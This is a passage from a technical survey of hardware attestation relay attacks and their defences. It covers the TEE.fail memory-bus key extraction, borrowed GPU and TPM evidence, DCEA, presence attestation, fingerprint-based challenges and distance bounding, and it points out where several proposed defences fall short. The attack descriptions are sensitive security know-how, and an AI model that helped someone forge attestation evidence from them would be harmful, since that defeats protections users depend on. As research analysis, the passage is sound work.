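The applications also expected evidence from an Intel processor, which the researchers forged. Their device on the memory bus recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The processor's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation key and sign any measurements and report data they liked.

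The key came from a server with the status "UpToDate", so a verifier that rejects machines with missing security updates would still have accepted the forgeries. The equipment came from second-hand marketplaces and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

### What needed the stolen key, and what needed only forwarding?

The deception combined a forgery with a relay:

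| What the verifier believed | How the attacker achieved it | Stolen key needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software runs in an Intel TEE | Forged the processor's evidence | Yes |
| The connection ends in that software | Put a chosen value into the forged report data | Yes |
| A genuine Nvidia GPU is in confidential mode | Forwarded another computer's GPU evidence | No |
| The GPU and the TEE are in the same machine | Did nothing, because neither piece of evidence covered this | No |

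An attacker only needs access to a genuine Nvidia GPU, which could be rented, to borrow the GPU evidence, and doesn't have to extract a key from the chip.

The researchers could have borrowed the Intel evidence too, and avoided the hardware attack, if the application asked only for a nonce in the report data. If it also required session binding, a genuine confidential VM would put its own key in the report data, and the attacker would be relaying encrypted messages that they could not read.

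An attacker could also try running the approved software in a genuine confidential VM and borrowing only the GPU evidence. This fails if the software collects the GPU evidence itself and sends data only through the encrypted channel to that GPU, because the attacker then cannot substitute an unprotected GPU without being detected. The stolen key let the researchers replace this software with their own and still present the approved software's measurements. A system that collects GPU evidence outside the protected software would be easier to deceive, possibly without a stolen key.

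Adding a simple link between the two pieces of evidence would probably not have stopped TEE.fail. If every GPU had to sign a hash of the confidential VM's key, whoever controls the software next to the borrowed GPU could have it sign the hash of any key, and the attacker could write the same key into the forged Intel evidence. Putting the GPU's serial number into the Intel evidence would fail for the same reason. Links of this kind only help against attackers who cannot forge the processor's evidence.

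### How the makers responded

Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's notice covers 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in current processors, so a fix for these machines is unlikely.

AMD's processors are also vulnerable. The researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on a Zen 5 server, even though Zen 5 has a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. The feature doesn't affect a device attached to the memory bus. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.

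The weakness in the memory encryption isn't in Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia can influence how verifiers combine evidence from the GPU and the processor. It has worked with Microsoft and Intel on a format for the combined results, described below.

Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a server in a well-guarded data centre, but much less reassuring in networks that let anyone join with their own hardware, where users rely on TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. The researchers attacked BuilderNet, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that uses TDX, and showed that an operator could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being noticed.

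They also attacked Secret Network, whose members share one master key that their TEEs are supposed to protect. They took a private key directly from the protected program and used it to get the master key, without forging any evidence. Better protection for attestation keys would therefore not be enough, because the same equipment can reach other secrets in the TEE.

### Do current combined attestations tie the GPU to the processor?

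In April 2025, CENSUS tested a confidential VM with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Google Cloud. Intel's service for combined attestation did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the testers linked the two checks themselves:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the confidential VM. The program creates a new TLS certificate and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the report data.
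2. The client checks the Intel evidence, opens a TLS connection and confirms that the program uses the same certificate.
3. The program chooses a second nonce, attests the GPU and returns a signed result over this connection.
4. The client checks the result with Nvidia's attestation service and sends its workload to the same program.

The client now knows that the GPU result arrived through the attested VM. It doesn't have direct proof that the GPU is attached to that VM, so it has to trust that the program and the driver got the result from the right GPU. That is reasonable if the Intel measurements cover both the program and the driver. The client also has to trust the program to ensure that the result is fresh, because the program chose the GPU's nonce.

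Intel's service has since improved, but not much further on this point. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) describes how Intel's client software collects independent evidence from the confidential VM and from up to eight GPUs. Intel normally checks the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. The customer receives one signed token containing both results.

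The signature shows that Intel's service handled both results together, but not that they came from one computer. Intel's description allows the GPU's server to be "local or remote". A remote GPU isn't necessarily unsafe, because if the approved software has an encrypted channel to a genuine GPU in another building, the host still cannot read the data on the way. But the owner of that building may be able to attack the GPU physically, and the token alone doesn't identify the owner.

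Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define a format that Nvidia also worked on. It gives a common layout for the results of checking a TDX confidential VM and its Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. They write that customers must verify that all the components are "cryptographically bound" before releasing secrets.

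The layout includes an optional field for this, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The May 2026 draft doesn't define how a verifier should determine the value, so a customer would see the same "true" after a weak check as after a rigorous one. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not an adopted standard.

The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays the same after setup. The host must block anyone from attaching another GPU later, because the token reflects only the moment when the chips produced their evidence.

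Current formats mostly list the parts, and the newest one has a place to record whether a verifier has tied them together. Outsiders will find it hard to judge such a claim. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Borrowing a data centre's TPM

A verifier may also want a TPM's evidence when the software runs in a TEE, because the TEE's evidence doesn't show where the processor is. Location matters because someone with physical access to the machine can use the TEE.fail attack. A cloud company can certify the TPMs in its own data centres. A quote from one of these TPMs would then show that the TEE is in a guarded building, provided that both are in the same machine.

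Rezabek and colleagues describe how an attacker could break that condition with what they call a "mix-and-match" attack:

1. The attacker starts the approved software in a genuine confidential VM on a machine of their choice.
2. The verifier sends a nonce and asks for evidence from both the TEE and the TPM.
3. The local processor signs the TEE evidence.
4. The host forwards the TPM request to a machine in the data centre, whose TPM signs a quote with the same nonce.
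5. The attacker returns both. The verifier concludes that the confidential VM is in the data centre.

Both signatures are genuine, and unlike TEE.fail, the attack doesn't require a stolen key. The attacker must make the measurements on the two machines agree, but running the same software on both may be enough.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a defence called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It works differently depending on who runs the host software.

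### When the cloud company runs the host

Cloud companies commonly give each VM a virtual TPM, which is a program that behaves like a TPM chip. The company certifies its keys. In this setting, DCEA compares the virtual TPM's registers with the TEE's measurements:

1. The verifier asks the confidential VM for both kinds of evidence.
2. The VM requests a quote from the virtual TPM and evidence from TDX.
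3. The VM or the verifier compares the two. Both should describe the same startup, since both record the VM's firmware, settings and operating system.

The TDX and virtual TPM values can't be compared directly. For example, a single TDX register covers what the virtual TPM spreads over registers 2 to 5, so software has to replay the TPM's log to make them comparable. If the VM does the comparison itself, it can tell the verifier whether the values agreed without sharing the TPM's certificates, which can reveal the cloud region where a customer's machine runs.

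The comparison detects a quote borrowed from a machine that started different software. It cannot distinguish two machines that started the same software, and Rezabek and colleagues stress that the registers are not machine identifiers. The verifier therefore has to trust the cloud company to connect each VM to the right virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee, reasoning that a company caught attacking its own customers would lose more than it gained.

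### When a customer runs the host

On a bare-metal server, a customer rents the whole machine and installs its own host software. The building still belongs to the cloud company, but now the verifier cannot trust the hypervisor or the virtual TPM. DCEA adds a chain that begins at the physical TPM:

1. **Measure the host.** Intel TXT, a processor feature, measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program as the server starts. It records them in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM, which the cloud company has certified.
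2. **Seal the virtual TPM's key.** The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while registers 17 and 18 have the approved values. If the customer installs a modified hypervisor, the values change and the key becomes unusable.
3. **Hash the key into the TEE's evidence.** The confidential VM puts H(AK ‖ nonce) into its report data, where AK is the public half of the virtual TPM's key. The physical TPM also signs a hash of AK.
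4. **Check everything together.** The verifier checks the nonces, the certificates and the registers, and confirms that the key in the TEE's evidence is the one that signed the virtual TPM's quote.

Rezabek and colleagues list six attacks by a malicious host and say which ones matter in each setting:

| Attack | Example | Company runs the host | Customer runs the host | Intended defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
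| Relay ("mix-and-match") | Forwarding TPM requests to another machine | No | Yes | Nonces, key hash and sealed key |
| Forged quote | Inventing register values | Yes | Yes | Sealed key |
| Inconsistent measurements | Presenting TPM registers that differ from the TEE's | Yes | Yes | Register comparison |
| Interception | Changing messages on their way to a TPM | No | Yes | Signatures |
| Substituted identity | Using another TPM's certificate or key | No | Yes | Key hash and certificates |
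| Compromised component | Running a modified virtual TPM | No | Yes | Sealed key |

The "No" entries apply to a VM on a host run by a trustworthy cloud company, so they do little to help a verifier who doesn't yet know whether the VM is on such a host. An attacker with a machine at home could try to borrow a quote from a managed cloud VM, just as they could from a bare-metal server.

### What the proof covers

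Rezabek and colleagues also compare the real system with an imaginary one in which the TEE has a built-in function that truthfully attests to being in the cloud. They prove formally that no observer can tell the two systems apart, whatever a malicious host does. If a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the confidential VM and the virtual TPM must therefore be on the same physical machine.

The result depends on several assumptions:

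- Nobody can forge the signatures of a processor or a TPM.
- The processor isolates the confidential VM correctly.
- Nobody tampers with the hardware, and the cloud company certifies only TPMs in its own buildings.
- The attacker decides which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins.

One step also relies on a conjecture from the framework that the proof builds on.

Even under these assumptions, the design seems to have a gap. The confidential VM can reach a virtual TPM only through the host, so it hashes whichever key the host gives it. In the formal version of the protocol, the VM asks the host for a quote, receives it along with a public key, and puts a hash of that key into its evidence. A malicious host could get the quote from an approved machine in the data centre and pass on that machine's key. The VM's evidence would then contain a hash of the borrowed key, so the hash would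 match. The registers would also match if both machines had started the same software.

This is the cuckoo attack again, with the confidential VM in Alice's place. The proof rules out the attack because a sealed key cannot be used on another machine, but a relay only needs a signature from the machine that holds the key. The argument works only if approved machines never produce quotes for outsiders, and a cloud server that offers attestation to its clients does produce them.

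A verifier could close the gap if it had a list of which processor belongs with which TPM. The cloud company could publish one, since the TEE's evidence contains a chip ID and the company's certificate identifies the TPM. DCEA as described doesn't require this.

The security proof also assumes that attackers can't forge signatures, so it doesn't cover attacks like TEE.fail, which are a large part of the reason for wanting proof of location. An attacker who has extracted a key from a server at home could forge TEE evidence containing the hash of a data centre TPM's key. Checking the chip ID would help here too, as long as the verifier knew that the stolen key's processor didn't belong to the cloud company.

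In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) count time limits on simultaneous challenges among DCEA's defences, because a long relay adds a noticeable delay. They acknowledge that proof of location is only a snapshot that depends on the cloud company's records. A dishonest data centre operator could remove a certified machine from the building, and it would still appear to be there until somebody updated the records.

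### Delays and availability

The total delay is the sum of three parts:

T = T(TPM quote) + T(TEE evidence) + T(comparison)

Rezabek and colleagues timed each part over 500 runs. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, and a physical TPM took 0.55 seconds. TDX evidence took about 0.05 seconds on a managed Google Cloud VM but 1.1 seconds on a bare-metal server. The comparison took about 0.2 seconds.

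They total roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the managed VM. The bare-metal figures add up to about 1.6 seconds with a virtual TPM, or 1.3 seconds if the server produces the quote and the TEE evidence at the same time. The setting that needs the stronger defence is also slower. A delay of this size is tolerable once, when a client connects, but not if every request needs new evidence.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google fully supported both settings. AMD's SEV-SNP records measurements only at launch, so most of the TPM's registers have no counterpart to be compared with. Arm's design for confidential computing has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no ordinary commercial hardware that included it.

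### Storing the expected TPM key in advance

*SGXIO*, the 2017 design, does not trust whichever TPM the host presents. Its protected program, which SGX calls an enclave, already holds the right TPM's key, encrypted for its own processor. This pairs the processor with the TPM, which DCEA seems not to do. The enclave also stores redundant data with the key to detect changes to the stored copy.

SGXIO suggests that the company that assembles the computer should supply the key. The enclave could contain a list of approved companies' public keys, which would stop an attacker from registering their own TPM.

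Even with the right TPM, an attacker can borrow evidence within a single computer. SGXIO uses a small trusted hypervisor, which the enclave checks through the TPM, to protect keyboard input and other user data from a compromised operating system. But SGX doesn't distinguish between copies of an enclave based on where they run. The operating system could start a second copy in a fake environment and give it the quote that the TPM produced for the first copy.

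The quote would come from the right TPM and accurately describe the right hypervisor, but that hypervisor would not be protecting the second copy. The attacker could then impersonate the user, for example by sending fake keyboard input to a banking application. SGXIO prevents this by having the hypervisor hide the TPM from the operating system, so only an enclave started by the hypervisor can obtain a quote.

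## Can a person standing at the machine tell which chip is answering?

Unlike the hospital, Alice can see and touch the machine she wants to check. But the PC's screen and sockets work through its operating system, which may contain malware. Parno therefore looked for ways to connect her checking device to the TPM without that software, or to give her the TPM's key by a route that malware can't reach. All of these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the PC's hardware.

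### Connecting to the chip directly

The most direct solution is a port wired only to the TPM. Malware never receives the device's messages, so it has nothing to forward. If the port has its own shape, Alice can't plug the device into the wrong socket. The difficulty is getting computer makers to agree on a new port and pay for it.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write that an attacker can get around even direct channels, but the cable attack they describe needs malware between the socket and the chip. It wouldn't work against a port that bypasses the PC's software completely.

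Existing ports don't let a device bypass malware on the PC to reach the TPM. A USB device can't communicate until the host computer contacts it, so malware controls the communication. FireWire, an older type of port, lets a device read and write memory addresses by itself, and the TPM is available at some of those addresses. But software on the PC decides which ones, so malware can direct the device to a fake TPM.

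Parno also considers late launch, a processor feature that starts code in a protected environment while the PC is running and sends the code's measurement to the TPM. If the processor also sent this measurement to Alice's device, the device could check the code and then use that code to reach the TPM. Over USB, though, malware can fake a launch and send the measurement of good code. Preventing this would require a special port to the processor, and a port to the TPM is simpler.

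The last hardware option is a button that starts a signed program, which connects the checking device to the TPM. Malware can't override the button. But the device can't detect whether Alice has pressed the button, so if she plugs the device in before pressing it, malware can still carry out the cuckoo attack.

A light that only the secure hardware can switch on would be easier to use. *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation* (Ding and Tsudik, 2018) discusses such a light for phones. It shows that the phone's own chip is active, but as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, it doesn't identify the chip's key. Malware could let the local chip turn on the light while a different chip answers the verifier. This attack would fail if the light blinked out the key for a camera to record. Ding and Tsudik also suggest something similar, but they doubt that phone makers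 would reserve a light or a port for security alone.

### Reading the key from the machine

If Alice has a hash of her TPM's public key, her device can reject every other TPM. The computer's maker could print the hash as a barcode on the case for her to photograph with her phone. Malware on the PC can't change the label, but malware on the phone could report a false match. Parno expected this risk to grow as phones became more complex. At a public kiosk, an attacker could also cover the barcode with one for their own TPM.

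The maker could instead print the hash as letters and digits, which Alice types into a simple checking device. A 128-bit hash takes 26 characters if each character represents five bits. Malware on the PC can't interfere with this either. If Alice makes a typing mistake, the device will almost certainly reject the right TPM rather than accept a wrong one, and she will have to type the hash again.

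The third way is to restart the PC and have the BIOS, the firmware that runs first, display the key. Malware in the operating system isn't running yet at that point, but malware that has replaced the BIOS can display any key. Many motherboards in 2008 lacked protection against BIOS replacement, and Alice couldn't tell which ones were protected. She would also have to connect her device only after the restart, because malware could deceive it before then.

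Parno considers the dedicated port the most secure option because it leaves almost no room for user error, doesn't depend on keeping a secret and needs no software updates. He thought makers were unlikely to add one because of the cost. Among the options makers might realistically adopt, he prefers the typed string because the checking device doesn't need a camera and can be simpler. He admits that both choices are debatable.

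### Presence attestation

Both of Parno's options, a special port and a printed key, depend on the manufacturer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid both in *Presence attestation*. In their setting, a user checks a phone with a trusted laptop, and the attacker has a second, genuine phone elsewhere.

They first consider having the chip display its key on the phone's screen. This fails because malware can display a key without involving the chip, and the user has nothing to compare it with. Their solution is for the chip to report something about its surroundings that the user can check:

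1. The laptop checks the chip's certificate, then encrypts a random number and a new secret key k so that only this chip can read them.
2. The chip signs the random number together with a hash, made with k, of a small trusted program that it has started on the phone.
3. The laptop checks the signature. It now shares k with some genuine chip, but not necessarily the one in the user's phone.
4. The trusted program reads one of the phone's sensors and sends the reading to the laptop, with a code made from k to show that nobody has altered it.
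5. The user or the laptop checks whether the reading fits the phone in the user's hand.

In a relay, the distant phone has k. Malware can't change that phone's report without knowing k, and the trusted program stops other software from writing to the sensor's memory. The distant phone therefore reports its own surroundings.

In the easiest version for the user, the trusted program reads the phone's GPS position, and the laptop marks it on a map. This took the phone about 0.4 seconds in the tests. But an accomplice's phone nearby would report the same place, and an attacker with the right equipment can fake GPS signals.

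In the scene version, the user writes something like a random number on a whiteboard and photographs it with the phone. The laptop then displays the photo that the trusted program sent. Malware on the user's phone can defeat this by taking the photo and sending it to a screen in front of the distant phone, which photographs the screen and signs the result. Zhang and colleagues think that reflections or poor image quality might give the copy away, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues think a normal user couldn't tell the difference. The second view seems safer, since the user has no original photo to compare with the copy.

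### Can a camera and a screen copy the signal in time?

Zhang and colleagues designed their third, visual version to resist this kind of copying. The user points the phone's camera at the laptop's screen, which displays a random picture. The trusted program returns the picture along with timing data, and the laptop rejects the phone if the transfer took too long.

In the prototype, a screen took 16 milliseconds to draw a picture and a camera produced a frame every 33 milliseconds. An honest transfer includes drawing the picture, waiting up to one frame for the camera to capture it, and delivering the captured frame to memory:

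longest honest time = 16 + 33 + 33 = 82 ms

A relay adds another screen and another camera. Even if both cameras capture the picture without any wait, the relay takes

shortest relay time = 2 × 16 + 2 × 33 = 98 ms

To widen the gap, the researchers also built a version in which the laptop and the phone take turns displaying and photographing pictures. They ran each version 50 times without an attack, then simulated relays with ordinary digital cameras. All times are in milliseconds:

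| Version | Average honest time | Longest honest time | Limit | Shortest relay | Average relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 64.0 | 81.7 | 82 | 110.0 | 129.9 |
| One exchange in each direction | 127.5 | 156.3 | 164 | 220.3 | 248.3 |

The laptop detected every relay and never rejected an honest phone.

But an attacker might use faster equipment. For the version with exchanges, the gap between the limit and the fastest possible relay is

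gap = n × (D − C + d + c)

Here n is the number of exchanges, D and C are the screen and camera times of the honest devices, and d and c are those of the attacker's extra equipment. If d and c are close to zero, the gap is positive only when D is larger than C. Zhang and colleagues say that a 60 Hz screen and a camera that takes 120 frames per second would meet this condition by about 8 milliseconds.

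Their prototype doesn't meet the condition, because 16 − 33 is negative. An attacker with nearly instant equipment could relay one exchange in as little as 147 milliseconds, under the limit of 164. Most attempts would still be too slow, because the attacker can't control when the honest cameras capture a frame, and more exchanges would make a lucky result rarer. The experiments show that the check catches relays that use ordinary cameras, but they didn't include the best equipment an attacker could buy.

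A hidden camera near the user is a bigger problem. If it is the camera on the accomplice's phone and can see the laptop's screen, the attacker doesn't need to copy the picture through a second screen. Zhang and colleagues suggest a privacy film on the laptop's screen, and concede that the scheme fails if the attacker is in the room and secretly takes a photo.

The check also requires a lot from the user, who has to position the devices and tell the laptop how fast the screen and camera are. For exchanges in both directions, each device's camera has to face the other's screen. In the prototype, the user also had to judge whether the pictures matched. Zhang and colleagues hadn't done a user study, and Ding and Tsudik still listed one as future work a year later.

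### Using a fingerprint as the challenge

The root of trust identification problem is to determine whether the chip that answers belongs to the device in hand. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that if a machine can send a challenge, another machine with similar equipment can repeat it elsewhere. Their solution therefore uses a person's fingerprint as the challenge.

The scheme depends on the fingerprint sensor having a direct connection to the protected hardware, as it does on many phones, so that the operating system can't supply false readings. It doesn't check who the user is, and anyone's finger will do:

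1. The user places a finger on the verifier's sensor.
2. The verifier chooses a random challenge, hides it using the fingerprint, and sends the result over an encrypted channel to the chip that has answered.
3. The user places the same finger on the device's sensor.
4. The chip uses its own reading of the fingerprint to recover the challenge, and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature.

In a relay, neither chip can produce the right signature, because the distant chip receives the hidden challenge without the fingerprint, and the local chip reads the fingerprint but can't decrypt the challenge.

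Two readings of a finger are never identical, so the fingerprint can't serve as an ordinary encryption key. The researchers use a "fuzzy vault" instead. The verifier turns the challenge into the ten coefficients of a polynomial:

P(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + a₉x⁹

It calculates the polynomial at 20 features of the fingerprint, such as places where a ridge ends or splits, and mixes the resulting 20 points with 200 random ones. Any ten correct points determine the polynomial. A chip with a similar reading can find enough of them, but without the fingerprint, the chance of picking ten correct points at random is

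C(20, 10) / C(220, 10) ≈ 1 in 320 billion

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

A single guess is therefore almost certain to fail. But the vault also includes a hash for checking guesses, so someone who obtained the vault could use a large group of computers to try all 320 billion combinations. The encrypted channel protects the vault from malware, though not from an attacker like Parno's, who can extract the distant chip's keys. The researchers' model excludes such hardware attacks.

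An attacker could also copy the user's fingerprint and press the copy onto the distant sensor. The user can make this harder by choosing a different finger or asking somebody else to help, since the attacker needs to have the right copy ready.

On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, recovering the challenge took 1.14 seconds and signing it took 0.08 seconds. In tests on a public fingerprint database, the prototype accepted about 80% of matching readings and almost no wrong ones. About one honest attempt in five would fail, so the prototype falls well short of the researchers' own definition of a complete protocol. Allowing three attempts would raise the success rate to about 99% if the failures are independent.

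In a second version of the protocol, the verifier can be remote. The user brings a phone whose chip the verifier has already identified and touches both the phone and the new device. The phone's chip sends the fingerprint to the verifier, which then checks the new device. This works even if the phone's operating system is untrustworthy, but someone still has to be standing at the new device.

### Pairing and installing devices

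Device pairing also relies on someone who identifies devices by sight. Ding and Tsudik consider it easier than presence attestation because pairing normally assumes that both devices are trustworthy. Sethi and colleagues question this assumption with the Bluetooth attack described earlier, in which a compromised device causes the user's phone to pair with a hidden third device.

This is worse than a cuckoo attack in one respect, because the compromised Bluetooth device can drop out once pairing is complete, whereas Alice's PC has to keep relaying messages. The phone and the hidden device then communicate directly, and their connection survives even if the user destroys the device they thought they had paired. Measuring response times is unlikely to help, because the hidden device is within Bluetooth range and answers the phone itself.

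Sethi and colleagues also found an unexpected attack with their formal model, involving two honest users. Each user tries to pair a good device with a compromised one, and the two compromised devices cooperate so that the good devices end up paired with each other. In Bluetooth, the compromised devices can work out the six-digit codes from messages they overhear. Deriving the codes from the Diffie-Hellman shared secret would prevent this attack but not the simpler one.

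The researchers demonstrated the same problem with EAP-NOOB, a protocol for registering new devices with a server. A user who installs a web camera may have to show it a QR code from the server. A compromised camera can send a picture of the code to the attacker, who shows it to another camera. The server then adds the attacker's camera to the user's account, even if that camera is in a different building on the same network. The IETF has since standardized the protocol as RFC 9140, which includes a section on misbinding in its security considerations.

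*FIDEM* (2026) describes a related threat to networks of connected devices, in which a compromised device claims to be a different product from the same manufacturer to get broader network permissions. The compromised device may have a legitimate device perform cryptographic operations for it.

Like Parno, Sethi and colleagues suggest printing identifiers on devices, but they think keeping a record of which devices an organisation owns is more practical. The section after next covers such records.

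Some phone users already check each other's devices in person with Auditor, an app from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. The phones scan QR codes from each other's screens. At the first check, the app confirms that the evidence from the phone being checked leads back to a known root certificate. It also creates a permanent key in that phone's secure hardware, so the app can recognise the same phone in later checks.

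The QR codes alone don't appear to prevent a relay at that first check. Malware on the phone being checked could send the code to a genuine phone of the same model and display the genuine phone's reply. If this worked, later checks would keep matching the wrong phone.

### Which machines can a person check?

These methods suit laptops, phones and machines that someone is installing. They are less reliable at a public kiosk, where earlier visitors may have replaced a label or altered the hardware. Parno acknowledges that his assumption of intact hardware may not hold there.

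The hospital never sees its rented server. It could ask someone in the data centre to read a label or touch a sensor, but then it would have to trust the cloud company's staff, and it chose a confidential VM to avoid that. Even honest staff might not notice an attack. In the mix-and-match attack that Rezabek and colleagues describe, someone inspecting the machine in the data centre would find a genuine TPM and no malware, because the confidential VM runs elsewhere.

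Some protected environments also can't take part in these checks. Zhang and colleagues rule out Intel SGX for their scheme because it has no protected access to devices such as cameras, so the operating system could supply any picture.

An organisation that owns its servers is in a better position, because its own staff can check each machine when they install it. *TEE Anchor* makes the organisation responsible for guarding its machines and for buying them from a trustworthy source. A remote verifier can benefit from the staff's check only if they record which chip they found.

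## Can response times show that the genuine platform is near?

A remote verifier can time a machine's answers. No signal travels faster than light, so a very quick answer can't have come from far away. In 1994, Stefan Brands and David Chaum used this fact in a protocol that let a customer's smart card check that it was talking to the nearby cash machine. Their technique, distance bounding, measures the time between a challenge and its answer to set an upper limit on the answerer's distance. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists contactless payments, wireless car keys and access cards among the systems that need this protection against relays.

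### One bit at a time

The limit comes from a simple formula:

distance ≤ c × (t − t_processing) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, t is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and t_processing is the time the answering device takes to compute its answer. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

Small timing errors become large distances:

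| Uncertainty in the timing | Uncertainty in the distance |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm |
| 1 microsecond (µs) | 150 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |

The verifier also has to subtract the shortest processing time that any acceptable device could achieve. If it subtracts 10 µs and the attacker has a device that needs only 2 µs, the attacker gains 8 µs, enough to hide a relay distance of 1.2 km.

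Brands and Chaum therefore kept slow calculations out of the timed step:

1. The verifier chooses n random bits, and the genuine device chooses n random bits of its own.
2. The verifier sends its first bit. The device immediately replies with its own first bit, and the verifier records the time. They do the same for the remaining bits.
3. The device signs all the bits that both sides sent.
4. The verifier checks the signature and uses the slowest reply to calculate the distance.

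If an attacker puts a relay next to the verifier while the genuine device is far away, the relay can't wait for the device's replies, because they would arrive late. It could send the device guesses of the verifier's bits in advance, and then answer the verifier on time. But the device signs the guessed bits, so the signature matches the verifier's real bits only if every guess was right. For n bits, the probability of that is 1/2^n, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The relay could instead guess the device's replies and forward the verifier's real bits, but its chance would be no better.

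The timed reply has to depend on a secret that only the genuine device has. In the Echo protocol, the device returned the verifier's random number by ultrasound. This required no secret, so a box near the verifier could send the same reply. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the device sends bits that it has kept secret until then, and the signature later shows that the bits were its own.

A later protocol by Hancke and Kuhn uses a key that both sides already share. Before the timing starts, each side uses the key to calculate two lists of bits. In each timed round, the verifier sends a bit that selects one of the lists, and the device only has to look up one bit in that list to answer. An attacker who questions the device in advance can learn one of the two possible answers for each round. The verifier asks for that answer half the time, and a random guess is right in half of the other cases,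 so the attacker passes a round with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. It takes about 48 rounds to reduce the attacker's chance of passing them all to one in a million.

### Why this doesn't work with a TPM

A TPM has no command for exchanging single bits, so a verifier has to time a whole signature. Parno reported that identification operations on the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more. Light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed a signature.

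If the verifier subtracts nothing for processing, a response time of half a second gives a distance limit of 75,000 km, but no two places on the earth's surface are more than about 20,000 km apart. To reduce the limit to one metre, the verifier would have to know the processing time to within about 7 nanoseconds. Parno found that this time varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands.

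### Catching the Cuckoo

In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) tried a statistical approach rather than calculating a distance. They asked whether a relay's extra delay would show up over a long series of quotes.

In this scenario, the attacker has stolen a public kiosk and replaced it with an imposter. The imposter forwards challenges to the stolen kiosk, whose TPM answers them. The user has a smart card that can already identify the kiosk's attestation key, so the attacker can't substitute a different TPM.

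The smart card gets a signed time stamp from the TPM, requests a series of quotes, and gets a second time stamp. It checks the quotes and compares the elapsed time with earlier measurements from a clean setup. If both checks pass, the card releases a passphrase that means the user can go ahead. Otherwise it releases a different one as a warning.

The relay goes unnoticed if

2 × (network delay + the imposter's processing time) ≤ normal variation

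The researchers timed the two halves of the connection separately. They ran several hundred series of 200 messages with a TPM in a Dell desktop, and 1,600 such series with SIM cards. Each TPM series took about 149 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per message. Using a one-tailed test at the 95% level, they set the limit at 0.82 milliseconds above the average for the whole series. To move the necessary data in that time, an attacker would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second. The researchers argue that this would require a cable, which someone inspecting the kiosk would see.

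A test at the 95% level wrongly flags about 5% of honest runs even when the timings are normally distributed. These timings weren't, and the limit was based only on their largest cluster. In the TPM data, 46 of 398 runs (12%) fell into clusters that were at least 4 milliseconds slower, and nearly half of the SIM card runs took 0.6 seconds longer than the others. If the card allowed for the extra 0.6 seconds, the attacker could use that time too, and would need only about 20 megabits per second. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are likely and that they hadn't measured how often they occur. They also didn't run an actual relay, so the paper has no detection rate.

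The method also fails if the user, like Alice, doesn't know the kiosk's key, because the attacker could then answer with a faster TPM. A TPM just 1% faster would save about 1.5 seconds over the series, roughly 1,800 times the limit.

### ProximiTEE: timing an enclave

Dhar and colleagues had more success with Intel SGX, because an enclave can run a program that answers much faster than a TPM can sign. They attach a small trusted device, the ProximiKey, to the target machine's USB port. Puddu, one of the designers, describes the process in a doctoral thesis:

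1. The remote verifier opens an encrypted connection to the ProximiKey, which it recognises by its certificate.
2. The ProximiKey attests the enclave in the usual way, learns its public key and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. The ProximiKey sends a random number r through this connection. The enclave decrypts it, adds one and returns r + 1, again encrypted.
4. The ProximiKey repeats this for a total of 50 rounds. It accepts the enclave if at least 15 replies arrive within 186 µs.
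5. The verifier sends its data to the enclave through the ProximiKey.

The slow signature comes before the timed step, but the timed step still needs a secret because only the attested enclave has the connection's keys. Calculating a reply took 6 to 10 µs, or up to 20 µs under heavy load.

The researchers ran 20 million rounds in total, with and without a simulated relay to a second computer over a one-metre Ethernet cable. They made several assumptions in the attacker's favour. For example, they assumed that the second computer had its answers ready in advance, and they halved the measured network delays to imitate a perfect network adapter on the attacker's side.

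| | Average reply | Range of 95% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the target machine | 185 µs | 150–200 µs |
| Enclave reached through the relay | 264 µs | 209–650 µs |

Puddu calculates from these measurements that the ProximiKey would wrongly reject an honest machine about once in 43 million attempts and would accept a relay with a probability of 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴.

The second figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each reply independently beats the limit with probability p, the chance of passing is

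P(pass) = Σ C(50, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(50−i), summed from i = 15 to 50

The published result corresponds to a p of about 0.0009. If better equipment raised p to 0.5, the relay would pass about 99.9% of the time.

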